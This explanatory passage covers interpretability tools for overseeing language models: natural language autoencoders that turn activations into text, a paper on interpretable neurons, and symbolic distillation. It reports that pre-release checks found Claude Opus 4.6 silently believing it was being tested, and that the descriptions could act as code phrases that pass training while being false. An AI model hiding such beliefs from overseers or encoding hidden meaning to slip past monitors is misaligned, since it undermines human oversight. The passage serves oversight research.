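*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such translator. It uses two copies of the language model under study. One learns to turn a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the other to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about what the numbers represent.

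During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers corroborated these findings with other methods. In another test, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, and those with the translator did better than those without.

This method works on a large commercial language model, which nobody has managed to replace with formulas. An overseer can read the descriptions it produces without learning any mathematics. However, training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so a false one could still score well if it helped the second copy reconstruct the numbers, as a code phrase would. Wentworth's worry about names therefore applies to whole sentences.

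The translator's descriptions also apply to one moment at a time, so even a thousand reassuring ones don't rule out a worrying one on the next prompt. A formula that controls a cart covers every position on the rail, including those the cart has never visited. This makes the formula more useful for overseeing a system with a few measured inputs. Text descriptions are currently more practical for a language model, although an overseer has to treat them as leads to investigate.

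Some researchers still aim to understand the mechanisms themselves. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent jumble in neurons to weak tools and to flaws in the design of early image networks, whereas researchers had often attributed it to networks packing unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In the last layer of one such network, ordinary design improvements raised the share of neurons that were easy to interpret from almost none to at least 99 per cent.

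If the hypothesis holds for language models, it could also help symbolic distillation. The search for a formula could use neurons with known meanings as inputs instead of compressed mixtures of 1,536 numbers. People could then test whether each neuron's name fits before they rely on the formula.
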